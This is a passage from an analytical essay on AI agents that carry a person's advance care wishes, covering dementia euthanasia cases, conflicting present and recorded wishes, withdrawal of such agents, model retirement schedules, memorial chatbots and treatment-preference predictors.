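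In the best-known case, from 2016, a Dutch nursing home doctor put a sedative in the coffee of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease who had asked for euthanasia in a directive. In the home, she had sometimes said that she wanted to die and sometimes that it was too soon. She stirred during the procedure, and relatives held her while the doctor finished. Prosecutors charged the doctor, but a court acquitted her in 2019. The Dutch Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that a doctor may act on a written request from a patient with advanced dementia if the case meets the legal conditions.

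Doctors rarely do so, and de Boer and colleagues report six cases for 2022. Jakhar, Ambreen and Prasad (2021), in *Right to Life or Right to Die in Advanced Dementia*, cite a study of 2,269 Dutch physicians in which 85 percent could conceive of granting a request for assisted dying from a patient with cancer, 40 percent from a patient with early dementia, and about 30 percent from a patient with advanced dementia.

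In 2023, de Boer and colleagues asked 30 experts in medicine, ethics and law to judge statements about such cases over three rounds. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous arguments and could reconsider. Three of the statements concern what the patient expresses now.

| Statement | Medical experts who agreed | Ethicists who agreed | Lawyers who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one should ever ignore the patient's current expressions and behaviour | 100% | 89% | 71% |
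| A wish to live, however inarticulate, must take precedence over the directive | 100% | 89% | 57% |
| Euthanasia requires some current communication, at least non-verbal, between doctor and patient | 89% | 63% | 25% |

The first two statements passed the researchers' threshold of 80 percent agreement overall, but the third did not. Each group had only seven to nine members, so one person's vote could change the group's percentage by more than ten points. The panelists were professionals, so their votes don't measure what people who write directives want.

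Some of the lawyers argued that if a sign of wanting to live always overrides a directive, the law permitting directives becomes almost meaningless. One added that when a patient's behaviour is inconsistent, it is unbalanced to give signs of a wish to live more weight than signs of a wish to die. Experts on the other side said that death is irreversible and that a healthy person may not foresee who they will be with dementia. The difficulty of foreseeing this applies equally to someone who asks in advance for every possible treatment, so irreversibility seems the stronger reason for favouring a wish to live.

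Euthanasia requires a doctor to kill the patient, while the driver only wants doctors to leave him off a machine. Doctors' reluctance to perform euthanasia is therefore weak evidence of what they should do for him. The panel's experts also agreed that nobody else can request euthanasia for the patient, which would exclude software too. They found conditions such as "if I have to go into a nursing home, I want euthanasia" unworkable. An agent could easily detect the move, but the move doesn't show that the person is suffering, so the agent should never treat it as meeting such a condition.

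### How stable are people's preferences?

A fixed agent could also misrepresent people who changed their minds before they lost capacity and never updated the record. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research indicating that only 70 percent of patients' preferences for end-of-life care are stable over time. A 2014 systematic review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found that results varied between studies. More than 70 percent of preferences stayed the same in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures.

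Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences were generally more stable among seriously ill patients than among older people without a serious illness. They were also more stable among people who had done advance care planning, and refusals of treatment tended to be more stable than requests for it. This is mildly encouraging for the driver, whose statement is a refusal he made through planning. But people who plan may have firmer views to begin with, so the finding doesn't show that planning makes preferences stable.

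If three of the driver's ten recorded preferences have changed, the agent will still present all ten alike, and a doctor won't know which three are wrong. Showing when he last confirmed each one would help, because a refusal he repeated at six reviews is better evidence than one he gave once. Some apparent changes may only reflect uncertainty, since a person who is unsure may give different answers on different days. In that case, the agent should convey the uncertainty as well as the latest answer.

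The stability figures are a good argument for regular reviews while the driver has capacity. They can't show whether his plea at 80 is the same kind of change of mind, because that depends on the philosophical dispute between Dworkin and his critics.

### How much leeway do people want to give?

The person can help settle the conflict by saying in advance how strictly others should follow their recorded wishes. In a 1992 study, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues interviewed 150 American dialysis patients who still had capacity. They asked whether each patient would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway the patient's doctor and surrogate should have to override that choice if that would be in the patient's best interests.

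Thirty-nine percent of patients would allow no leeway in following their earlier statement, 19 percent would allow a little, 11 percent a lot and 31 percent complete leeway. An agent that always followed the statement would suit the first group but not the last. No default would suit both, so set-up should include asking the person how much leeway to allow.

A later study points towards more leeway. In 2000, Christina Puchalski and colleagues reported on American hospital patients who had said whether their own resuscitation preferences or the judgement of their family and doctor should prevail if they lost capacity. About 71 percent of 513 very old patients and 78 percent of 646 seriously ill patients chose their family and doctor. These patients had only two options and were answering about resuscitation, so their percentages are not comparable with those of the dialysis patients. Both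 studies are old, and attitudes may have changed.

The driver might let his neighbour depart from the ventilator statement if the driver seems happy and the doctors are unsure about his prognosis, but not just because the decision is painful. Prince and colleagues suggest that a predictive model based on a person's own data could include the weight they give to their own wishes, their family's views and professional advice. An advocate agent can ask the driver directly how he weighs these and record his answer in his own words.

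In both studies, the leeway was for human beings. A patient who lets a daughter use her judgement has not agreed to let software reinterpret the record. A patient can therefore want an agent that never changes and also want to give the human decision-maker a great deal of freedom.

### Asking in advance to be overruled

Some people want their earlier wishes to hold even if they later object. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, a person with a mental illness asks for treatment that they expect to refuse when they are unwell. Someone with bipolar disorder might ask to be admitted to hospital early in a manic episode, before they spend their savings or wreck their marriage, and tell doctors to ignore their protests.

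Hindley and colleagues asked about this in their bipolar survey, and 719 respondents (77 percent) said a self-binding statement was definitely or probably a good idea. The survey had a low response rate, and the wording may also have raised this figure, since the question began by saying that some people think such statements are a good idea.

People who did not trust health professionals had 57 percent lower odds of endorsing self-binding and being willing to write a plan with a doctor, after adjustment for age, gender, ethnicity, education and other diagnoses. This is unsurprising, since a self-binding directive permits doctors to use force. People who had experienced compulsory treatment were more interested than others, but this association was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many factors.

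The few people whose advance plans have been used rate them fairly well. Of 88 respondents whose plan had been used in a crisis, half felt that staff had respected it highly or completely, and 60 percent thought they had recovered faster because of it. These were plans of all kinds, though, and nobody knows how the same people would have fared without one.

It is hard to decide when the directive should start to bind. Hindley and colleagues describe a proposal by two of their co-authors, Tania Gergel and Gareth Owen, in which the patient writes a personalised capacity assessment with a clinician they know and with family or friends. Doctors could then recognise the loss of capacity earlier and admit the person before much damage is done. Another proposal relies on a personalised account of the risk to the patient instead of on capacity. An agent could deliver either document to the hospital,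 but a clinician would still have to judge whether the description fits the patient's current state.

Doctors may also honour these directives selectively. When Hindley and colleagues did their survey, English doctors could use the Mental Health Act to overrule an advance refusal of psychiatric treatment. A fifth of the respondents thought that people should be able to use a plan to refuse all medication. Doctors might well admit someone early anyway, so a request for early admission has a better chance of success than a refusal of treatment they want to give. An agent for someone with bipolar disorder should advocate equally strongly for both.

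Self-binding is easier to justify for bipolar disorder than for dementia, because people recover from a bipolar episode but not from advanced dementia. After an episode, they can say whether the doctors were right to ignore their protests, and rewrite the directive. They may also feel that what they said while ill did not come from their true self.

The driver could still use a self-binding clause for delirium. He might write at 74 that if he is confused after an operation and tries to pull off his oxygen mask, the staff should gently keep it on for up to a week. He would probably be himself again within days and could then change the clause. If he doesn't recover within the week, the clause should lapse, because he was overruled on the expectation that his confusion would pass.

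### What the agent should do when he objects

Four simple rules are available for an agent whose principal now seems to want the opposite of what he recorded.

| Rule | View that supports it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the old wish | Dworkin's precedent autonomy | Doctors let a man die who has come to want to live |
| Report both wishes | Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act, and Franklin-Hall's view that old and new values can both count | A moment of fear gets the same weight as a considered decision |
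| Pause on objection | Dresser's and Jaworska's concern for the present person, and the Dutch panel's priority for a wish to live | Any objection can silence the record, and treatment goes ahead by default |
| Defer to a human | The patients who would give their surrogates leeway | The human may ignore both wishes, or may not know the patient |

An agent that repeats only the old wish is hard to defend, even for someone who agrees with Dworkin. Dworkin requires that the person did not change his mind while he could still run his own life, and a doctor who never hears about the current plea has no reason to check whether he did. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, distinguish AI systems that assist people from ones that dominate them or treat them with unjustified paternalism. An agent that passes on a man's old wish but not his current plea, when he can no longer switch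 it off, comes close to domination, even if he wrote its instructions.

The pause works well if it stops the agent from arguing but still lets it disclose. If the agent withheld the ventilator statement whenever the driver objected, the doctor would not know that the driver had ever refused. The cousin could also get the statement withheld by asking the driver "Do you want to die?" and reporting his answer.

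A pause also favours treatment, since doctors will usually keep a patient alive while they wait. That is reasonable for a few days, because they can stop a ventilator later but can't reverse a death. But the driver refused the ventilator to avoid weeks like his wife's, and each day of delay puts him through some of what he wanted to avoid. The pause should therefore have a deadline, such as three days, after which the neighbour and the doctors decide on the evidence they have.

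Any rule for an advocate agent has to include deferring to a human. The President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, wrote that "no legal instrument can substitute for wise and loving choices" made when the actual dilemma is clear. That is persuasive for a patient with a devoted family, but the driver has only one neighbour. If the neighbour can't be there, the decision may fall to a doctor who has never met him and who needs more from the record than a close relative would.

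The agent should probably report both wishes, stop arguing for either, and refer the decision to whoever has authority to make it. It would show the ventilator statement with its date, his reason, the date he last confirmed it and how much leeway he gave his neighbour. Beside it, the agent would show that he said "Don't let me die" today, what the nurse had asked him, how breathless he was, and whether he had said anything similar before. It should not add that he has changed his mind or is merely frightened. If he made a formal advance decision, the doctors need to see it at once, together with the plea, since the plea may affect whether the decision still binds them.

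The staff should write down these observations, because a transcript would not show a man turning his head away from a spoon. The Dutch experts thought that the meaning of such behaviour depends on its frequency, context, intensity and consistency. A care assistant who has known the driver for two years can judge these better than software can, but she may also see what she hopes to see. The record should therefore separate what he did from what she thinks he meant.

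The driver could choose a stricter rule for himself. At set-up, he could say that he wants no leeway, even if he later seems happy and begs for the machine. The agent should then show the doctors that instruction. It would make it much more likely that he had foreseen this conflict, which is the kind of evidence Dworkin's argument requires. The agent should still report his plea, even if he told it not to, because hiding what he is saying now would deceive the people who have to decide.

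For most daily matters, his present wishes should prevail, and the agent needn't be involved. The exception is a small choice that touches a deep conviction. Suppose he had been a vegetarian for 40 years on moral grounds and now reaches for another resident's sausages. The agent could show the staff what he said about eating meat and why. They might first offer him a vegetarian sausage. If he refuses it and reaches for the meat again, the neighbour would have to decide how much the old conviction should count. If he keeps objecting to the agent's involvement in his life, that may be a reason to end its role.

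## When should the agent be withdrawn, and how?

Withdrawal ends the agent's authority, in part or altogether. Participants in the Singapore workshops thought a care planning agent should stop once it had conveyed the person's wishes, because "it ends the chapter". That works for a single decision about CPR, but the driver may need his ventilator statement several times over ten years, and the company, the model or the neighbour may be gone before he dies. Sim and colleagues list oversight of when such agents start and stop among the main risks still to address, but they don't propose a procedure.

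### Grounds for withdrawal

Withdrawing the agent can mean suspending it temporarily, narrowing what it may do, or ending its authority permanently. The driver could approve rules like these at set-up.

| Ground | Who may invoke it | Evidence needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose fulfilled | The neighbour or the treating doctor | The people deciding have received the statement and made the decision | Ends that task only |
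| Revocation with capacity | The driver | His clear instruction, without reasons | Ends whatever he chooses, at once |
| Recovered capacity | The driver or anyone caring for him | A new assessment for the decision at issue | Suspends the agent for that decision |
| Sustained objection | The driver, or anyone who sees him object | Dated observations by at least two people | Narrows, and may end, its authority |
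| A suitable human takes over | That person or a court | Proof of appointment, and the person's acceptance | Narrows it to helping that person |
| Expired review date | Nobody; it happens automatically | The date | Suspends alerts |
| Failed fidelity test | The tester, or anyone who spots an error | A mismatch with the signed record | Suspends the faulty function |
| Misuse | Anyone | A credible report to suspend, an investigation to end | Suspends, then ends if confirmed |
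| Provider closure | The company, or the neighbour if it has vanished | A closing notice, or a service that no longer works | Ends that company's authority |
| Death | A doctor or the driver's executor | Official confirmation | Ends its authority over care |

Ending the agent's authority should take more evidence than suspending it, because the driver can't authorise a new agent once he has lost the capacity to do so. But even a short suspension can do harm if it falls on the day of the ventilator decision. If the cousin reports misuse that morning, his report should stop the agent's alerts, but the hospital should keep the signed paper copy of the driver's statement. The suspension should lapse after three days unless someone independent finds support for the accusation in the log.

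A missed review is weak evidence that anything is wrong with the agent, since the nurse who ran the reviews may have left. If missing a review ended the agent's authority, the people nobody checks on would be the first to lose their agents. A doctor who asks should still see the driver's statement, with a note that the review is overdue.

The record is also still useful after a human takes over. A court-appointed guardian who has never met the driver probably needs his statements more than a friend would. She might also dislike software that points out when she departs from them. She could turn off its alerts to her, but ending the agent's authority should also require the agreement of somebody the driver named, such as his family doctor.

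### When he tries to revoke it without capacity

Suppose the driver is 79 and a nurse is reading his statements on a tablet. He says, "Turn that thing off. I don't want it talking about me." When an assessor asks him what the agent does, he says it belongs to the television people. He lacks the capacity to revoke its authority, but he plainly wants it gone.

One possible rule is to honour every objection. Staff would not have to assess his capacity before respecting a "no", and he would be protected if an assessor had misjudged it. But an objection made on one bad afternoon could undo a plan that he made carefully at 74 and can no longer remake. The cousin could also get the agent withdrawn by frightening him into objecting.

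The opposite rule requires capacity, as English law does for revoking a lasting power of attorney. That protects his plan from a passing mood and from the cousin. But if he is judged to lack capacity, even wrongly, he can't withdraw software that passes on private facts about him, however much it distresses him. The staff may also start to treat his objections as symptoms and stop asking what is bothering him.

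A better rule would require less evidence to pause the agent than to end its authority. Any objection, with or without capacity, could pause the agent's alerts for a week. To end its authority, he would have to either have capacity when he objects or keep objecting, for example without prompting on three days and to at least two people. These numbers are somewhat arbitrary, and he could choose others at set-up. He shouldn't be able to waive the pause, because at 74 he can't know how much the agent will distress him.

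The staff can use the week to find out what he objects to. If he is happy for the nurse to read the same statement from paper, the tablet was probably the problem. If he objects to anyone reading about his wife's death, he may want fewer people to see the statement. If he now wants the treatment he once refused, removing the agent would not settle which wish should prevail.

If the agent's authority ends because the driver keeps objecting, his statement still stands, and English law still requires anyone deciding for him to consider it. He loses only the software that would send the statement at night or notice that a treatment conflicts with it. This is a small loss for someone with an active attorney, but it may be most of the agent's value for someone with nobody else to act for them.

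Applying the same removal threshold to everyone seems fairer than making the agent harder to remove for people who live alone, which would leave the loneliest people with the least power to get rid of it. It also seems fairer to make a named professional responsible for checking the record when there is no attorney.

### An agent needed in fifteen years

The model behind an agent is likely to become unavailable long before the agent's principal dies. ACPAgent, the Singapore prototype, used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed the original May 2024 version for shutdown on 23 October 2026. OpenAI has since announced that the August and November 2024 versions will shut down on 14 January 2027, nine months after the conference that published the study. After that, researchers could rerun the experiment on the same model only if OpenAI sold them dedicated capacity, which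 it says may be possible in some cases.

The dates in the names of OpenAI's models give a rough idea of how long each one lasts.

| Model | Date in its name | API shutdown | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
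| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 months |

If future models last about as long as these, an agent that works for fifteen years will need seven to twelve of them. An agent inside a consumer chatbot could have to change models even more often. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after the date in its name.

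OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down generally available models and at least three months for specialised versions, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown. It says preview models may get only two weeks. GPT-5 got six months, but OpenAI announced the January GPT-4o shutdown on 14 October, only three months ahead. A developer on OpenAI's community forum (2026) complained that this was "without required notice". OpenAI's list of shutdowns doesn't give a reason. A company that runs an advocate agent should therefore be prepared to replace a model in less than three months.

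The recommended replacement for a model can change after a company has begun testing it. In August 2026, OpenAI advised developers using GPT-5 to move to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that had spent the summer testing GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to decide whether to start again with the newer model.

The tools around the models are shut down too. OpenAI has set a closing date of 30 November 2026 for its stored prompts, its Agent Builder and its Evals platform, where developers test models. A company that kept the driver's test cases only on Evals would lose them unless it moved them before then. Fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further on its own examples, shut down along with the models they came from, so fine-tuning a model on the driver's statements would be a poor way to preserve them.

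These are one company's policies, and others may give longer notice. The company running the agent could instead use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep, so nobody could force it to switch models. But it would have to maintain the computers for fifteen years, and attackers would have had plenty of time to find the old model's weaknesses.

### What can outlast the model

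The driver's own words don't depend on any model, so the company can keep them as plain text and audio in common formats, with a copy on paper. The test cases from set-up can also last if each includes the request, who made it and the response the driver said was right. Nothing important about him should exist only inside the model or in the company's private format.

His signed grant can outlast a model if it states the limits he sets and the conditions for replacing the software. If it permits only one model version, it will stop working when that version is retired. He could also name a second company to take over, or let the neighbour choose one that accepts the same limits. A digital signature can become weak as computers improve, so an independent archive should add a new timestamp, using a newer method, while the old signature is still secure.

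OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare their outputs before switching. The driver's agent needs a stricter check, in which the tester compares the new model's responses with those the driver approved, because small differences between successive models can add up. One model might summarise "not if I'm never coming off it" as a refusal of permanent ventilation, the next as a refusal of long-term ventilation, and a third as a refusal of ventilation. Each summary is close to the one before, but the last would wrongly cover three days on a ventilator after an operation.

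Total scores can also mislead. Two models might each pass 97 of 100 tests, but the old model's three failures could all be clumsy paraphrases, while the new model's could include sending the driver's file to his cousin. Somebody should read every case where the result changed. A single disclosure to the wrong person should block the replacement, however well the new model does otherwise.

Repeatedly replacing the model adds risk, even with careful testing. If each new model had an independent 5 percent chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests missed, the chance of at least one such fault in ten replacements would be about 40 percent. The 5 percent is only an illustration, but because the risk accumulates, the model should do as little as possible. If ordinary software checks the recipient and displays the driver's exact words, a new model only has to find the right statement.

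If no replacement passes in time, the company should switch the model off and leave a searchable file that authorised doctors can open. The driver would lose the alerts about conflicts, but his statements would still be available.

### What people lose when a product ends

Advocate agents are still proposals, so the closest evidence about losing one comes from companion apps and general chatbots. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison observed that people who already relied on the model for life advice could experience its removal without warning as a sudden loss. OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers had asked for more time to move important tasks, such as creative work, to another model.

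On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day. Fortune (2026) calculated that this could be about 100,000 people. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". Some complained that the extra guardrails in GPT-4o's successor discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed.

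These reports don't show how many of the 100,000 were distressed, since people who post about a loss are probably more upset than most. Research published in Nature Human Behaviour in September 2026 may provide better evidence. It examined users' reactions to major changes to ChatGPT and Replika, an AI companion app, and Bolwig reports that it found feelings of loss and distress related to attachment.

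The driver would also be unable to complain in public, as ChatGPT's users did successfully in 2025. A man with advanced dementia may not understand why a familiar voice has stopped, and he may keep asking for it. Bolwig thinks courts may have to decide how much weight to give an emotionally important relationship with an AI when they assess a person's best interests. If the driver had come to depend on talking to his agent, whoever planned its withdrawal would have to consider that as well as his medical record.

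This is a good reason to keep an advocate agent dull. It doesn't need a warm voice or daily conversations to show a doctor what the driver said about ventilators. If he wants company, a separate service could provide it, so a fault in the advocate agent would not take away his companion.

The practical danger of withdrawal is greatest when the driver has no one else. Suppose the neighbour has moved away and only the agent has been reminding new doctors that he recorded his wishes. If the agent stops, the paper copy may still be in a file that nobody opens. Medda and Gong argue that when someone has no family carer, the answer is to make a service's responsibility visible rather than automate more of the important decisions. Somebody at the driver's clinic should agree to check the file whenever he goes into hospital.

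A dangerous agent should be stopped even if no human has accepted this job. If the agent is sending private statements to the wrong people, it has to stop at once, and the company or the clinic should treat finding a human as urgent. If the company only wants to close the service, it should have to keep the searchable file open until someone accepts the job.

### A withdrawal, step by step

Suppose that the company running the driver's agent announces on 1 March that it will close on 1 June.

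1. The company gives notice. It tells the driver first, with a nurse there to explain, and then the neighbour, his doctors and the care home. The notice states why the agent is closing, what will stop and when, and whom to contact with an objection.
2. It hands over the statements and any unfinished work. Suppose the agent has told the hospital that the care plan omits the driver's ventilator statement, and nobody has replied. Under Medda and Gong's rule, the company stays responsible until the neighbour or someone at the clinic accepts that task. An email that nobody answers is not a handover.
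3. Someone revokes the agent's credentials. The neighbour or another person whom the driver named cancels the grant, and the company deletes its access keys. The hospital then tests the old credentials to make sure they no longer work.
4. The company signs a final record. It lists the statements the agent held, what it sent and to whom, the requests it refused, and the reason for its withdrawal. The clinic checks the statements against the version the driver signed.
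5. The company deletes what nobody needs and arranges storage for the rest. His statements go to the clinic and the neighbour. An independent archive keeps the log for as long as a legal claim might need it, with access limited to people investigating a complaint. The company deletes the model's paraphrases and working notes unless they are evidence in a dispute, along with any backups.
6. A month later, the clinic checks that doctors can find the statements and that nobody is still sending requests to the old address.

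When the agent is withdrawn because of misuse, the order changes. Someone should revoke the credentials before giving notice, so that the person misusing the agent can't download the record first. The company should also keep the log and any disputed paraphrases until the investigation ends, even if the driver asked for early deletion.

A bankrupt company might do none of this. His doctor and the neighbour would then have to rely on the copies he gave them at set-up, so someone should replace those copies after every review. The neighbour also needs a way to cancel the grant through the identity provider without the company's help.

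The steps are simpler if the driver had capacity when he revoked the agent. He can refuse the handover and ask for everything to be deleted except the records required by law. The person running the process should check that he understands this would also delete his ventilator statement, since he may only want to get rid of the software.

### Memorial use after death

The agent's authority over the driver's care ends when he dies, but the company would still have his voice, his reasons and his stories about his wife. It could easily turn these into a chatbot for the people who miss him. The participants who imagined a memorial thought its purpose should shift from representing decisions to commemorating the person or offering reassurance. The 45-year-old widow, who wanted any memorial to be a separate product, thought simulated reactions might reassure the bereaved. Sim and colleagues report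 that a 47-year-old woman worried that a lifelike figure or recorded voice might intensify grief, and thought such features should be optional and come with support.

The researchers took their questions from *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024), a framework for agents that represent the dead. A generative clone acts for a living person and becomes a generative ghost when that person dies. The framework has seven parameters: who created the agent, when people first use it, whether it presents itself as the person or as a representation of them, how many agents there are, whether it evolves, whether it has a body, and whether it represents a human or something else, such as a pet.

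Two of these parameters concern time. The deployment timeline specifies whether an agent starts before or after death. Morris and Brubaker expect many ghosts to begin as clones that answer email or do other work for living people. They think designers should plan how a clone's behaviour and abilities will change when the person dies. The cutoff date specifies whether the ghost stays as the person was or continues to develop. In one of their examples, a ghost of a dead child could remain a young child forever or appear to grow up.

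The cutoff date concerns whether the ghost's personality evolves, not when the ghost stops operating. A ghost with a static personality could run for decades, so the framework also needs an end date. For a care planning agent, the end date may matter more than the cutoff date.

A memorial also needs abilities that an advocate agent should lack. A generative ghost, as Morris and Brubaker define it, can produce new material in the person's character, such as an opinion on an event after their death. That might comfort a grieving friend, but an invented opinion about ventilators could mislead a doctor. If one product did both jobs, the company would have to prevent the memorial functions from being used to answer the hospital's questions.

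Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, built a memorial chatbot called "Fredbot" to represent his father. It avoids most of this problem by answering relatives only with exact quotations from letters and other material his father left. A similar chatbot would still need separate permission from the driver. He agreed to let doctors read about his wife's last three weeks, but he may not want the cousin to read that account after the funeral.

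Keeping the products separate would also help the neighbour. Morris and Brubaker suggest that a ghost might one day arbitrate disputes over a will. If a care agent stayed active after the driver's death, it could draw the neighbour into an argument with the cousin about money, based on remarks the driver made about hospitals. Morris and Brubaker also warn that notifications from a ghost could pull mourners into conversations they hadn't chosen. They note that grieving practices differ between cultures, so a conversation that seems unhealthy in one place may be normal in another.

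Even a welcome memorial can cause a second loss when it closes. Morris and Brubaker call this a "second death" and give the example of MySpace, a social network that suddenly removed some features and effectively erased memorial messages from people's profiles. A ghost could disappear because the company fails, the family can't afford the fees, a government bans it, a hacker disables it or new computers can't run it. If the driver wants to leave something for his neighbour, a few recordings that the neighbour can keep would be safer than a chatbot that depends on a subscription.

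## Would an agent that predicts or decides serve the person better?

An advocate agent can do little when the driver never spoke about the decision. Suppose he is 79, the neighbour has moved abroad and his kidneys fail. The agent can show the hospital his ventilator statement and report that the record contains nothing about dialysis. A doctor who met him that morning then has to guess whether he would want it. Software that predicted his choice or decided for him might do better.

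### The case for more autonomy

Gaps like this are common because no record can cover everything. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler point out in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) that even the most detailed directive can't give clear instructions for every clinical situation. Six treatments, five prognoses and four stages of dementia already make 120 combinations, and the driver would tire before he had considered them all.

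More advance care planning may not help much. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite a review that found no evidence that it influences medical decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. They want to build an alternative, so they have a reason to stress planning's failures, but even its supporters call its record mixed.

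Human surrogates are flawed too. They misjudge the patient's wishes in about a third of hypothetical cases, and many feel stress, guilt and doubt about their decisions. Some people have no surrogate. Choo told Asia Research News that for a growing number of people, the fair comparison "is AI versus nothing, or a stranger who has never met them", rather than AI versus a loving and well-informed relative.

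Choo's comparison is a good argument for giving the doctor any reliable information about the driver, including a file of his own statements. It doesn't by itself favour an agent that predicts or decides. The case for such an agent also requires evidence that its answer is better than the one a doctor would reach after reading the file.

### How accurate are surrogates?

The "third of cases" figure comes from a 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler. It pooled 16 studies in which patients said whether they would want a treatment in an imagined situation, such as a long coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately guessed the answer. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers, the review found that surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. More than 90 percent of the scenarios involved treatment to save or sustain life.

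Later work gives similar figures, though not all of it is independent. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) states that accuracy rarely exceeds 68 percent even among close relatives, but cites the 2006 review for this. Prince and colleagues put the error rate at a third to a half. A review of studies relevant to dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median agreement of 71 percent, with a range of 33 to 100 percent. With a range this wide, an average of two-thirds is a poor guide to how well a particular surrogate would do on a particular question.

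Evidence is mixed on whether discussing treatment preferences makes surrogates more accurate. In the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed, it didn't, and surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the default next of kin. *I Wish I Knew*, which concerns older couples, cites research in which discussion only made surrogates less likely to answer that they didn't know. This could be harmful if surrogates become more confident without becoming more accurate. But the dementia review includes a 1994 study that linked earlier discussion to higher accuracy, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values. A general chat with the driver may therefore not be enough for his neighbour to know what he would want.

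Accuracy figures can also make surrogates look better than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about imagined strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted the patient's answer 96 percent of the time. But 97.5 percent of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" for everybody would have been right slightly more often.

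Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. If *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance from how often each side says yes, then

kappa = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *a* is 0.96 and *e* is about 0.951, so kappa is only 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Across the four scenarios in the study, raw agreement averaged 76.5 percent, but kappa was never above 0.18. Any predictor's agreement should be compared with chance in the same way.

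A good surrogate does more than predict. The neighbour could ask what dialysis involves, notice that the driver is in pain or demand a second opinion. Hospitals may also fail to act on what a surrogate tells them. *Assessment of Discordance Between Surrogate Care Goals and Medical Treatment* followed 363 incapacitated hospital patients, of whom 46.6 percent received at least one treatment that conflicted with the surrogate's goals for their care. Ten received CPR. A more accurate prediction wouldn't have helped these patients if the staff ignored it, but an alert about the conflict might have.

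### Predicting from people like him

Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the standard design for a population-based preference predictor in 2014. Researchers survey a large number of people who have capacity, asking about their age, education, religion, health, values and experiences, and about what treatment they would want in various situations. They then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient loses capacity, a doctor enters the patient's characteristics and medical situation, and the model returns a probability, for example that 80 percent of people like the driver would accept dialysis.

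Shalowitz and colleagues had already tried a much cruder version that used no information about the individual. Their rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterward, and would otherwise refuse it. In scenarios from the surrogate studies, the rule matched patients' answers 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for surrogates.

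Both scores are higher than 68 percent because the scenarios suitable for the comparison were easier than the rest. The researchers also had to decide how the rule would treat vague phrases such as "unlikely" to recover, which may have raised its score. Even so, the near tie counts against the view that surrogates contribute intimate knowledge of the patient. The rule would work poorly for the driver, though, because it works best for patients in a coma, and he can still communicate but barely remember.

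Funer and Hempeler describe three ways, proposed by Rid and Wendler, that a hospital could use a prediction: as an aid to discussion, as a weak default that the hospital follows unless the surrogate objects, or as a strong default that yields only to compelling evidence about the patient's values. As Wendler described the weak default to the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck, a doctor would tell the surrogate that the tool predicts the patient would refuse dialysis, and that the team plans to follow this prediction unless the surrogate has reason to think otherwise. A surrogate who knew the patient's view could still overrule the prediction, and one who didn't would no longer have to make the decision alone. If the patient had no surrogate to object, the weak default would work like a strong one.

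Critics say treating the driver based on what similar people want fails to respect him as an individual. This objection is strong if the prediction replaces something he said, but weaker if the alternative is a doctor's hunch, which also draws on other patients, only less systematically.

Bias is a harder problem. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and attributes this partly to cultural differences and partly to historical mistrust. A predictor that uses ethnicity may stereotype a Black patient who doesn't want resuscitation, but ignoring ethnicity may serve patients badly if their group's preferences differ from the majority's. More data wouldn't settle whether a preference that arose from mistrust should count like any other.

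### Predicting from his own words

Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor, the P4, in 2024 to answer the complaint about treating patients as members of a group. Developers would fine-tune a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records, interviews and answers to imagined treatment choices, so that the model's output becomes more like that material. After the patient lost capacity, a doctor would describe the situation to the model and ask what the patient would want. The model would produce an answer and perhaps some reasons.

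In the driver's case, developers might fine-tune a model on a long interview and twenty years of his messages to his brother. The hospital would then use it to predict whether he would accept dialysis three times a week. Earp and colleagues compare such a model to a "digital psychological twin", but they intend it to supplement human judgement. They also want people to choose in advance which data it may use. As of April 2026 they had not finished and formally tested a detailed prototype.

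They have since clarified that the P4 should identify the treatment that best fits the person's deeper values, which may differ from what the person would actually choose. In their example, a patient would refuse intravenous medicine because of a morbid fear of needles, but the P4 should not recommend refusing it for that reason.

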